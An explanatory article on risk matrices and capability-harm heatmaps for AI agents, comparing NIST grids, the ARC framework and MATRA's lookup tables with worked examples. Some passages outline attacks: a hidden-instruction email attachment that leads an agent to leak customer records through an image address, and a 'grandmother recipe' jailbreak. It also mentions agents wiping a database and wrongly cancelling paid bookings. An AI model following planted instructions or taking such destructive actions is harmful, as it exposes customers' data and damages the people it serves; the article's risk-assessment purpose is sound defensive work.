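# Risk matrices for AI capabilities and harms, and the limits of HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW ratings

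## What a table of AI capabilities and harms shows

Organisations that build or deploy AI systems often summarise the dangers in a table. The rows list what the system can do, such as plan a task on its own, read company files or run code. The columns list the kinds of harm that could follow, such as financial loss or loss of privacy. Each cell contains a rating, usually HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW, on a red, amber or green background. A manager can read the table within a minute, and may use it to decide whether to release the system or which safeguards to pay for.

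The HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW ratings in the coloured table come from the risk matrix, which engineers and security officers used for decades before anyone applied it to AI. Most of the table's strengths, and many of its faults, also come from the matrix.

### The terms

*Risk* is the possibility of harm, described by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. This is close to the definition in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal computer systems. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over a stated period, such as the next year. NIST adds that an assessor's likelihood rating is a score based on evidence, experience and judgement, not a probability in the statistical sense.

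*Severity*, which NIST calls impact, is how bad the harm is if it happens. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) defines severity by the worst potential consequence, while NIST's guide defines impact as the harm one can expect. Two people using these different definitions can therefore rate the same event differently without either making a mistake.

A *capability* is an action or skill that an AI system can carry out with the tools and access it has. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, use the word in nearly this sense for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. They separate capabilities from tools because several search tools all give an agent the same capability, searching the internet, while one connection to a code-hosting site can give it several capabilities.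 *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, instead uses *capability* to mean something a well-built agent ought to have because it prevents a known failure.

A *harm category* is a type of damage. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, groups unauthorised transactions and money-losing decisions together as financial and economic harm. Harms in the same category can differ in severity. In an example from *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a privacy harm can be a draft that someone can still withdraw or an irreversible disclosure to outsiders.

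A *rating* is the label in a cell. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. Khoo and colleagues expect AI agents to carry significant residual risk even with several safeguards in place.

### Two tables that look alike

A *risk matrix* has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The designer divides each axis into bands and gives every pair of bands a rating. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for military projects, says each axis typically has between three and eight bands. The ratings are set before anyone assesses a particular system, so the matrix works as a rule for turning a likelihood and a severity into a rating.

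A *capability-harm heatmap* has capabilities on one axis and harm categories on the other, and it holds results. To fill a cell, a rater imagines how this capability could lead to that harm, picks a likelihood and a severity, and looks up the rating in a risk matrix. The rater then copies the rating into the heatmap and leaves the two inputs behind. A heatmap with three capabilities and three harms therefore stands for nine passes through a risk matrix. Eighteen judgements went in and nine words came out. (A rater who writes HIGH straight into a cell has made the pass in the head, or has skipped it. The finished table looks the same either way.)

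People confuse heatmaps with risk matrices because both are coloured grids. A quick way to tell them apart is to swap two rows. This makes a risk matrix meaningless, because its rows run in order from rare to frequent. A heatmap loses nothing, because its rows are capabilities with no natural order, such as "sending messages" and "autonomous planning". A red corner in a heatmap therefore comes from the order in which somebody happened to list the capabilities, while a risk matrix has one by design.

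### Where the risk matrix came from

The US military adopted the risk matrix in stages. Its 1969 system safety standard sorted hazards into levels but had no grid. The 1977 revision defined risk as "an expression of possible loss in terms of hazard severity and hazard probability". It named four categories of severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and six levels of probability, from frequent to impossible. The Department of Defense also suggested giving numbers to the two scales and combining them to rank hazards, but it didn't print a grid until the 1984 edition, in an appendix, according to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a short slide history from 2005.

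The 1993 edition added example probabilities, from more than one in ten for "frequent" to less than one in a million for "improbable". McAllister and Turner, who worked for the US Air Force and the arms maker Raytheon, say that a committee chose these figures and that one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed too low to reach. In *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1*, Moseman (2024) searched the older mathematical and engineering literature for the matrix's origins and found no testing or mathematical foundation. A tool can work without either, so the more damaging criticism is the risk analyst Tony Cox's, that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

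Computer security took up the same device. In a guide of 2002, NIST printed a grid with three bands on each side, and gave each band a number so that the reader could see where the ratings came from:

| Likelihood | Low impact (10) | Medium impact (50) | High impact (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | 10: LOW | 50: MEDIUM | 100: HIGH |
| Medium (0.5) | 5: LOW | 25: MEDIUM | 50: MEDIUM |
| Low (0.1) | 1: LOW | 5: LOW | 10: LOW |

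Each score is the likelihood multiplied by the impact. Scores above 50 are HIGH, scores above 10 and up to 50 are MEDIUM, and the rest are LOW, so only one of the nine combinations is HIGH. NIST conceded that the choice of levels may be subjective. In 2012 it replaced this guide with one that uses five levels each for likelihood and impact, and warned that risk assessments "are often not precise instruments of measurement".

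People who assess AI adopted the same tool for understandable reasons. A table of ratings takes an afternoon, whereas Khoo and colleagues consider a detailed, customised assessment of every agent unsustainable in the long run. A table also needs very little data. The 1977 standard used words instead of numbers because designers can seldom quantify a hazard's probability early in a project, and in 2012 NIST still thought a qualitative assessment with only a few factors might suit a system about which information is vague and highly uncertain. A newly built agent with no record of accidents matches that description well. The finished table fits on a page that a non-specialist can read, which the UK Ministry of Defence counts among the main advantages of risk matrices.

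### An invented office agent

The following example is made up. A firm of two hundred people wants to give its staff an AI agent for routine office work. The agent breaks a request into steps, reads and updates the firm's files, and writes to customers and suppliers. The firm's security officer lists three capabilities and three harms. The harms are ordinary ones: Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes it, also names data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The officer's heatmap looks like this:

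| Capability | Loss of privacy | Financial loss | Service disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous planning | LOW | MEDIUM | MEDIUM |
| Access to company data | HIGH | LOW | MEDIUM |
| Sending messages | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | LOW |

Managers would normally see only that. Behind it lies the officer's working, which uses the 2002 grid:

| Capability and harm | Event the officer had in mind | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
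|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, privacy | The agent gathers more personal records than the task needs | Low | Medium | 5 |
| Planning, financial | The agent pursues the wrong task for days and misses a deadline | Medium | Medium | 25 |
| Planning, disruption | The agent repeats a failing step and ties up the order system | Medium | High | 50 |
| Data, privacy | The agent shows personnel files to staff with no right to see them | High | High | 100 |
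| Data, financial | The agent corrupts the payment records | Low | High | 10 |
| Data, disruption | The agent overloads the database with repeated queries | Medium | Medium | 25 |
| Messages, privacy | The agent sends a personal file to the wrong customer | Medium | High | 50 |
| Messages, financial | The agent promises a discount that the firm has to honour | High | Medium | 50 |
| Messages, disruption | The agent fills shared inboxes with needless mail | High | Low | 10 |

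The overloaded database is one of Khoo and colleagues' sample risks for agents. The other events and all the levels are invented.

Two of the LOW cells have the same score for opposite reasons. The officer thinks corrupted payment records are unlikely but would be grave, while needless mail is almost certain but trivial. A sensible firm would keep backups of the payment records and limit the number of messages. But both cells are green on the heatmap, so someone who sees only the heatmap has no reason to treat the two risks differently.

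### What two cells leave out

Written as a sentence, the cell for company data and loss of privacy would be, "The agent's access to company data carries a high risk of loss of privacy." The cell next to it would be, "The agent's access to company data carries a low risk of financial loss." Each sentence lacks at least four things a reader would need, though both sound complete.

Neither has a time period. Suppose the officer put the chance of corrupted payment records at 0.1 for the first year. If the firm keeps the agent for five years, and the chance is the same and independent each year, the likelihood of at least one such event is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Multiplying that by the impact of 100 gives 41, which falls in the MEDIUM band. The rating has changed only because the period is longer.

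The cells also don't show who is harmed. The officer was thinking of the firm's money, but a supplier who goes unpaid for a month because of the corrupted records might not call the risk low. Different kinds of harm also fall on different people. *AI Harmonics* (2025) sets harm categories against nine groups of stakeholders and finds that harms to human rights and civil liberties concentrate on users and vulnerable groups, and much less on investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, describes each use of AI by its domain, purpose, capability, user and subject, but the rows of a heatmap record only the capability.

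Ratings also differ in how they account for safeguards. Under NIST's 2002 definitions, likelihood is high only if existing controls are ineffective, and low if they prevent or significantly impede the event, or if the attacker lacks motive or skill. A rating made this way describes residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Other raters score the system without safeguards first and account for them later. What the firm should do about the HIGH cell depends on which method the officer used. If the officer rated the agent without access limits, the obvious step is to add them. If the limits were already in place, they have not been enough, and the firm may have to keep the agent away from personnel files altogether.

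Finally, the table omits how confident the rater is. The officer may have based the LOW for financial loss on ten years of incident reports on similar software, or may have guessed it, and the cell would be green either way. To address this, NIST recommends writing a reason beside each value and suggests using ranges instead of single values, and the UK Ministry of Defence suggests error bars.

A firm could supply all four in a note under the table, but two larger questions would remain. The first is which tests, incidents or expert judgements justify rating one cell HIGH and the next LOW. The second is what the ratings can legitimately be used for. HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. The UK Ministry of Defence considers risk matrices good for comparing the issues within one system but ineffective for understanding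 absolute risk. Yet firms regularly want to add up the ratings, compare one agent with another, or allow a release only if no cell is red.

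## Choosing the capabilities and the harm categories

The security officer had to choose three capabilities and three harms before rating any cells. Another officer might have listed "running code" or "unfair treatment of staff" for the same agent and ended up with different red cells. This choice determines which dangers get rated and how many times the same danger is rated.

### What belongs in a row

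The officer's three rows describe different kinds of things. Sending messages is a capability. Access to company data is a permission, which the firm grants and can withdraw; the matching capability would be reading and changing files. "Autonomous planning" combines a skill, breaking a request into steps, with a degree of *autonomy*, which is how far the agent works without a person's involvement.

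These capabilities are worth separating because a firm can change one without changing the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision for the designer. In the paper's example, an agent that can use only a calculator has very few possible actions, but it is highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background. An agent with many tools has less autonomy if it stops to ask its user for feedback. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

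*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction at the oil company ExxonMobil, using five levels for what an agent can do and another five for what the company allows it to do. The capability level caps the permission level, but the company can set permission well below that cap, just as an employee who could do a job alone may still need a manager's approval.

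An *affordance* is something in an agent's surroundings that makes an action possible. Khoo and colleagues count tools and access controls as affordances, and running code as a capability.

"Capability" also has a second meaning, which can be confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it for how well an agent performs on benchmarks, which are standard tests. A better planner in that sense should miss fewer deadlines, so more capability could mean less risk. In the officer's sense, each added capability is another way to cause harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications, covers both senses, since its types of risk include "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" and "lack of capability or robustness". A risk involves an event and some damage, and having a capability is neither of these. Either type would also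 make a poor column in a heatmap, because both the rows and the columns would then list capabilities.

### The ARC taxonomy

Khoo and colleagues supply a ready-made list of rows in their Agentic Risk and Capability framework, or ARC. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. ARC sorts 13 capabilities into three groups:

| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
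| Interaction | Conversation; handling images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; internet search; operating a computer by mouse and keyboard; using other software interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

The assessor then considers how the system could fail, using ARC's three failure modes. In *agent failure*, the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong aim. In *external manipulation*, an attacker tricks the agent. In *tool or resource malfunction*, something the agent relies on breaks, is inadequate or comes under an attacker's control.

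ARC calls the resulting damage a *hazard* and lists nine. Four concern security: harm to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to the control of identities and access. Five concern safety: illegal activities (including work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, harm to users, and misrepresentation (spreading false information).

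Each risk combines a capability, a failure mode and a hazard, so the lists allow 13 × 3 × 9 = 351 combinations. Not all of them make sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only those supported by research or real cases. Their draft register has 28 risks that come from capabilities and another 18 that come from an agent's components or design, such as corrupted memory or records too thin to reconstruct a failure. The framework's website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, also separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those specific to a capability. Baseline risks don't belong to any one capability, so a heatmap with a row for each capability needs an extra row for them or a separate list.

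Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for listing capabilities instead of tools. First, tools are numerous and change quickly, so rules for each one would be inconsistent and soon out of date. Second, counting capabilities lets an organisation apply more scrutiny to systems that can do more and less to simpler ones. Third, people without technical training understand "the agent can make payments" better than the name of a software connector.

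The points about turnover and plain language are convincing, but Khoo and colleagues' premise that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier is harder to accept. An agent that chats, reads images and searches the web has three of ARC's capabilities, and an agent that only makes payments has one, but few finance directors would consider the payment agent safer to leave unattended.

ARC also doesn't fully separate capability from autonomy. It defines official communication as publishing on an organisation's behalf *without human oversight*. If a clerk must approve the office agent's messages, the agent lacks this capability by definition, even though it writes just as well as before.

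### Tables with other axes

In 2024, David Campbell of Scale AI published a matrix with two axes, the user's intent, from benevolent to hostile, and the system's responsibility, from minor to catastrophic. It did not include capabilities. Correcting grammar is a minor responsibility, while access to financial systems is much riskier. *The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025) describes a third axis, model agency, with three tiers. *Tools* work within fixed bounds, *agents* adapt and pursue goals, and *collectives* are groups of agents whose joint behaviour may be unlike that of any member. A model moves from tool to agent when a developer gives it a web browser and a code interpreter.

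The intent axis covers something the officer's table leaves out. For example, a request for a grandmother's secret recipe may look innocent but actually seek instructions for making napalm. However, none of the three axes shows what gets damaged, so the matrix could help a firm decide which deployments to examine closely but would be less useful for choosing between backups and a limit on messages.

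*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security test for agents, keeps an axis for damage but replaces the capabilities axis with five sources of danger: a malicious user, untrusted outside content, a compromised tool or add-on, contaminated memory, and the agent's own mistakes. The damage axis has seven categories, covering the local computer, data, stored memory, system privileges, networks, abuse of business platforms, and money. Li and colleagues built 496 test tasks on this 35-cell grid, and 55 of the tasks involve no attacker.

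They keep the axes apart because one entry can lead to many kinds of damage, and the same damage can come from many entries. The office agent might send a personnel file to an outsider because a supplier's email contained hidden instructions, because a bought-in add-on copied files, or because the agent misread a vague request. All three belong under loss of privacy in the officer's heatmap, quite possibly in the same cell. They need different defences, and AgentCanary's grid puts them in three different cells.

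Contaminated memory appears on both axes. It counts as damage when an attacker gets the agent to store a false rule, and as an entry when the agent later acts on a false rule already stored. Li and colleagues define the two uses carefully, but a firm that borrows the grid would have to explain them to its readers.

Slattery and colleagues found the same division when they tried to merge earlier classifications. Some sorted risks by cause and others by hazard or harm. The team couldn't combine the two kinds, so they published two taxonomies. Capabilities are more useful as rows for a firm deciding which powers to give an agent, while entries are more useful for a security team deciding which attacks to defend against.

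### From capability to harm

Whatever the rows, a rater has to get from one side of the table to the other. For the office agent's HIGH cell, company data and loss of privacy, the path might run like this:

1. **Capability.** The agent can read and search files.
2. **Access.** Its account opens the personnel folder.
3. **Failure or misuse.** A manager asks for a summary of the team's workload, and the agent includes notes on sick leave.
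4. **Exposure.** The summary goes to the whole team.
5. **Damage.** Colleagues learn about an employee's illness.

The harm occurs only if every step happens, and the capability is only one of those steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent handles 2,000 requests a month and opens the personnel folder for 5% of them. In 2% of those cases it includes something it shouldn't in its output, and half of these mistakes reach someone with no right to the information. The firm can then expect 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 disclosure a month. If the firm restricts the folder so that the agent opens it for only 0.1% of requests, the expected number falls to 0.02 a month, or about one every four years, even though the agent's ability to read and search files is unchanged.

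Severity can change just as much. A folder of holiday dates and a folder of medical notes take the same capability to read.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, lists five factors that affect the severity of harm and five that affect its likelihood. They include the field of use, the sensitivity of the data and the complexity of the task. Only one, the scope of the agent's actions, is close to what a capability row records. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can leak data through an outside connection and can also take in malicious instructions through it.

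Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the security of AI agents, states that the severity of an agent's unintended action is "directly proportional to the agent's capabilities". One of Google's own examples, in which an agent accidentally shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike", is evidence against this. Sending him the payroll would do more harm than sending him a lunch menu, though the agent would use the same capability for both.

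Capabilities do limit which harms are possible. An agent with no way to pass on information can't leak it, though Google lists many ways to pass it on. Besides sending email, an agent can share a document or open a website whose address contains the stolen information. The rater still has to judge likelihood and severity from the rest of the path to harm.

### One danger in several rows

The officer put "the agent sends a personal file to the wrong customer" in the row for messages. It could just as easily go in the row for company data, since the agent has to read the file before sending it. If the officer entered it in both rows, the matrix would show two alarming cells for the same danger.

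ARC's draft register has the same problem on a larger scale. It lists *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, under internet search, computer use and file management. Exposure of personal or sensitive data also appears three times. The repetition is useful to an engineer, who has to guard each route separately, but it misleads anyone who counts red cells, because an agent that is easy to fool will be easy to fool in all three rows.

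Splitting a category can also change how important a danger seems. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. People judged a branch more important when it was shown as two branches. The effect may not be as large in a coloured table, but an officer who replaces "sending messages" with "sending email" and "sending chat messages" is splitting a category in the same way.

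Harm categories that don't overlap only partly solve this. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists 66 types of harm and aims to make them mutually exclusive. A single misdirected file can still cause both a loss of privacy and a fine. Each harm deserves its own cell, but separate ratings don't show that one event caused both. The practical fix is to write out each event in full, as the officer did, assign it to one cell, and mark the other cells it affects.

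### A harm with no column

A missing column in a heatmap is harder to spot than a repeated row, because an omitted harm doesn't leave a blank cell. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar problem with fault trees: people were quite insensitive to what had been left out.

The published lists all have gaps. None of ARC's nine hazards is named for financial loss or copyright, although its register includes unauthorised transactions and the copying of protected material. AgentCanary has a category for money but none for discrimination, which IMDA names as a risk of agents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a widely used list from DeepMind with six groups of risk, including misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. None of the six is named for financial loss or service disruption, which are two of the officer's three columns. The classifications that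 Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered an average of 8 of 24 types of risk, and the fullest covered 19.

The harm categories in a list depend largely on its sources. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds its categories from Reddit posts and has none for environmental harm or the welfare of AI systems. Incident databases miss harms that build up slowly. To look for these, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based job tasks, then sorted the scenarios into categories. Their categories for operational failures and strategic failures had no full match in any of the ten published classifications they checked.

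About 21% of the scenarios described workers losing their skills or ceasing to check what the agent produced. A language model generated the scenarios, so that percentage doesn't measure how often this happens in offices, though workers who reviewed a sample rated the scenarios' plausibility at 4.03 out of 5 on average. This harm could easily occur at the invented firm, where staff who read the agent's letters closely in March may be approving them unread by September, and the officer has no column for it. The model also wrote no scenarios about geopolitical and security risks, so that category exists only because the team added real incidents.

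If a column is as broad as "other", a manager learns from it that something could go wrong, but very little about what. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify risks with three lists, one of them Slattery and colleagues'. With that list, 52% of the answers fell into a single broad category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

It works better to test the columns on real events and add one when an event doesn't fit. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) did this when it extended its scheme to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents, and added a category for compliance, legal and audit problems, such as violations of the approval process.

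### One capability in two deployments

Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository with one that generates and carries out commands for an industrial chemical process. Both write instructions for machines, but a programmer can undo a change to the code, while nobody can reverse what the commands do in the chemical plant. Khoo and colleagues likewise note that an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but is unacceptable in legal work. A capability's rating therefore depends on its deployment, and a firm that copies a row of ratings from one deployment to another also copies guesses about the first deployment's data, users and safeguards.

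One remedy is to make the rows more specific. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its IT support agent's work by type of request and scored each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent resets passwords by itself but is not allowed to change permissions. Both tasks would probably count as managing systems in ARC, so a capability heatmap would have given them a single shared rating.

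Specific rows take more work, and they can't be reused when an agent is given a different job. The office firm would need a new table if it moved the same agent from the order desk to payroll.

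## How a cell gets its rating

The officer at the invented firm rated each cell by imagining one event, choosing two levels for it and reading the result off NIST's 2002 grid. Two published procedures for AI agents break this into smaller judgements and record most of them. Khoo and colleagues score the risks in their ARC framework from 1 to 5. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) passes three-level ratings through a chain of lookup tables. Both teams publish worked examples, so a reader can check how a rating was reached and how easily it could have been different.

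### Scoring risks with ARC

The team building an agent lists the agent's capabilities and looks up the risks that ARC's register attaches to them, along with the baseline risks that apply to every agent. It scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, called a *relevance threshold*, and the team drops any risk that scores below either minimum. For the remaining risks, the team looks up the recommended safeguards, which ARC calls *controls*. Finally, it judges the residual risk and adds controls if that risk is too high. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers firms to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, so the procedure may well spread.

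GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams*, a guide for organisations adopting ARC, defines the scores. In shortened form:

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, irreversible harm to people, or criminal liability | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely; observed in comparable systems |
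| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor harm such as stress | May occur under certain circumstances |
| 2 | Loss under $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely but possible |
| 1 | Little or no consequence | Rare |

Khoo and colleagues apply the procedure to two hypothetical systems. *Researcher* takes a question, searches the web and writes a report. Its company sets the thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. *Vibe Coder* lets people without technical training build simple web apps by describing them. Its company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3. These are some of the scores:

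| System and risk | Impact | Likelihood | Main reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: a malicious website plants instructions (prompt injection) | 4 | 5 | Harm can spread beyond the system; real attacks have worked without access to it | Kept |
| Researcher: controversial content | 3 | 4 | Users can ask about any topic; easy to bring about | Kept |
| Researcher: copyrighted text | 3 | 2 | Possible legal liability, but nobody has shown it in agents that summarise web pages | Dropped |
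| Vibe Coder: deleted database tables or files | 3 | 4 | The app is only a test version; similar tools have done this | Kept |

For Researcher, which has three capabilities, 38 risks apply and 10 pass the thresholds. Those 10 risks have 17 associated controls. For Vibe Coder, which has seven capabilities, 48 risks apply and 25 pass the thresholds.

### How much the thresholds remove

The number of risks fell from 38 to 10 only because the company decided which ones to work on, and nobody has made the agent any safer yet.

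Khoo and colleagues attribute Vibe Coder's longer list partly to its lower likelihood threshold. However, the same 9 of the 28 rows in Researcher's published score sheet pass under both Researcher's thresholds and Vibe Coder's. Lowering the likelihood threshold from 4 to 3 can only add risks that score exactly 3 for likelihood and at least 3 for impact, and Researcher has none. The figures of 38 and 10 probably come from an earlier version of the register.

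A second score sheet tells a similar story. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* scores 35 risks for a fact-checking agent that the agency's own staff built. The table below applies Researcher's thresholds, and four rules that GovTech Singapore gives as examples, to both sheets:

| Rule for keeping a risk | Researcher, of 28 | Fact checker, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own: impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 4 | 9 | 6 |
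| "Moderate", same as Vibe Coder's: both at least 3 | 9 | 6 |
| "Conservative": both at least 3, or impact at least 4 | 9 | 6 |
| "Aggressive": impact at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact 5 | 8 | 6 |
| A cautious bank: impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 2 | 11 | 10 |

Four of the five rules give almost the same answer. The risks that pass have likelihoods of 4 or 5, nearly all the others have 1 or 2, and each sheet contains a single 3. So most of the sorting happens in the scoring, before anyone applies a threshold. These agents may really have few risks of middling likelihood, or the scorers may have decided which risks mattered and then picked numbers to match. A finished sheet would look the same in both cases.

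The effect is harder to separate for Vibe Coder because Khoo and colleagues print a full score sheet only for Researcher. If Vibe Coder had kept the same share of its risks as Researcher, about 13 would have passed (48 × 10/38). The other 12 could come from riskier capabilities, the lower threshold or both.

The choice of threshold matters more for grave risks that are not especially likely. Researcher's thresholds would exclude a risk scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood but keep controversial content, which scores 3 and 4. Multiplying the scores ranks the first risk higher, at 15 against 12. Multiplying such scores is doubtful, but the dollar bands also rank the first risk higher. An impact of 5 means a loss above $1 million, and an impact of 3 means at most $100,000. Controversial content could have the larger expected loss only if "likely" were more than ten times as probable as "may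 occur under certain circumstances", which is impossible if the second phrase means anything above 10%.

No risk on Researcher's sheet has an impact of 5, so the problem doesn't arise there. All three of GovTech Singapore's named stances would keep the risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. But the "aggressive" rule keeps every catastrophic risk, however unlikely, while the "moderate" rule drops one with a likelihood of 2, so a start-up that moved from "aggressive" to "moderate" to be more careful would stop looking at some catastrophic risks.

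### What the scores take for granted

Khoo and colleagues give the deletion risk a 4 for likelihood, yet they describe such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". GovTech Singapore's definition of a 4 combines two ideas, that the event is likely and that someone has observed it in comparable systems. Only the second fits here, because a coding tool from the company Replit wiped a customer's database in 2025. A rare event sounds more like a 2, but a 2 would put the risk below Vibe Coder's threshold, and Vibe Coder would lose the control that keeps recoverable copies of deleted files. Keeping the risk was probably the right decision, but under this definition the scorers could reach it without settling how often deletion happens.

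Researcher's sheet also makes two different assumptions about the same users. Misaligned behaviour by the language model gets an impact of only 2 because a person checks the output, but unqualified medical, financial or legal advice gets a 4 because users are likely to trust the output. Either assumption is reasonable on its own. But if users check the output, the impact of bad advice should perhaps also be 2, and the risk would drop off the list.

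The scorers also treat safeguards inconsistently. They give a likelihood of 1 to untrusted text getting into the agent's instructions, because Researcher marks such text off from the rest. They give a 5 to tools that fail to clean their inputs, because attackers have easily exploited tools of that kind, but they don't mention whether Researcher's own tools are unprotected. The two likelihoods aren't comparable, because only the first takes a safeguard into account.

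ARC has three levels of controls: ones a team must adopt unchanged, ones it may adapt, and extra ones for high-risk systems. For example, a team can guard against planted instructions by filtering web content before it reaches the language model. But the procedure does not require the team to rescore the risk after applying controls. GovTech Singapore offers no standard template for residual risk because, it says, residual risk depends too much on how a system is used.

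The fact checker's team wrote three paragraphs about residual risk instead. One describes false information that spreads from one checking step to the next. The team had already scored a very similar risk, early mistakes that grow along the chain of agents, at 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and had dropped it because it fell below the threshold. Writing in prose brought that danger back into the assessment. But the prose can't show whether the controls reduced a likelihood from 5 to 4 or from 5 to 1.

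ARC produces two scores and a decision to keep or drop each risk, but no heatmap. A firm that wants to rate cells HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW has to add its own risk matrix.

### MATRA's lookup tables

MATRA produces a single rating, which the analyst works out again for each set of safeguards. The analyst maps how data moves through the system and lists the assets worth protecting, such as a customer database. The people responsible for the system then use Low, Moderate or High to rate how bad it would be if someone leaked, altered or blocked each asset. For each serious outcome, the analyst draws an *attack tree* with the outcome at the top, the objectives an attacker has to achieve below it, and the specific routes to each objective below that.

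In MATRA, "capability" means the attacker's technical ability, not what the agent can do. Van hamme and colleagues compare it with the skill a route demands and call the result *capability fit*:

| Attacker's capability | Route needs low skill | Route needs moderate skill | Route needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

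The analyst then judges how likely the route is to succeed against the existing safeguards, and combines this with the fit to get the route's likelihood:

| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker needs only one working route to each objective, so the objective takes the highest likelihood among its routes. The attacker needs every objective, so the outcome takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives. A third table, an ordinary risk matrix, turns that likelihood and the impact into a rating:

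| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

Van hamme and colleagues apply the tables to an invented user of the OpenClaw platform, a lone developer who runs an online booking service. The agent answers customer emails, runs commands and can query the live customer database. In one of their nine scenarios, a malicious customer with low technical ability steals other customers' records:

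1. **Getting instructions in.** The customer hides instructions in an email attachment. This takes little skill, so the fit is High. The agent is supposed to read customer emails, so no safeguard keeps the message out and the chance of success is High. The second table gives High.
2. **Getting records out.** The agent puts the records into the web address of an image in its reply to the developer on the messaging app Telegram. The app fetches the image automatically and so sends the records to the attacker. Nothing blocks this route. Whether it takes low or moderate skill, the tables give High.
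3. **Rating the outcome.** Both objectives are High, so the likelihood is High. The impact is High because of the legal consequences of disclosing personal data. The rating is Very High (9).

The developer might try a *sandbox*, a sealed environment in which the agent's commands have no network connection. This closes one way out, but the agent sends emails and Telegram messages from outside the sandbox, so the rating stays at 9. A list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes suspicious web addresses from replies work better. Together they reduce every way out to Low, and the rating falls to Moderate (3), even though the agent is as easy to trick as before. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the case study, since a developer could easily have added only the sandbox. ARC's worked examples contain no comparison of this kind.

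The fall to 3 depends on the judgement that getting the records out takes moderate skill, which makes the customer's fit Moderate and a well-defended route Low. If it takes little skill, the fit is High, the same route is rated Moderate, and the final rating is High (6).

### One accident, three possible ratings

MATRA also covers accidents. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent drops the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too, which triggers wrongful refunds. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk High (6) because its likelihood is Moderate and its impact is High.

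Both inputs depend on a convention. A scenario's impact is the worst across all its possible causes. The analyst rated the impact of an accidental change to the database as only Moderate, but the scenario's impact became High because a deliberate attack on the database would be worse. With the accident's own impact, the rating would be Moderate (4).

The likelihood is Moderate because Van hamme and colleagues cap an accident's likelihood at the chance of the underlying mistake. Their second table, which they use for attacks, turns a Moderate first input and a High chance of success into High. If they had used it here, the rating would have been Very High (9). The cap seems sensible, since a mistake can't do damage more often than it happens. Still, the same forgotten word can score 4, 6 or 9 even when the judgments about the agent stay the same.

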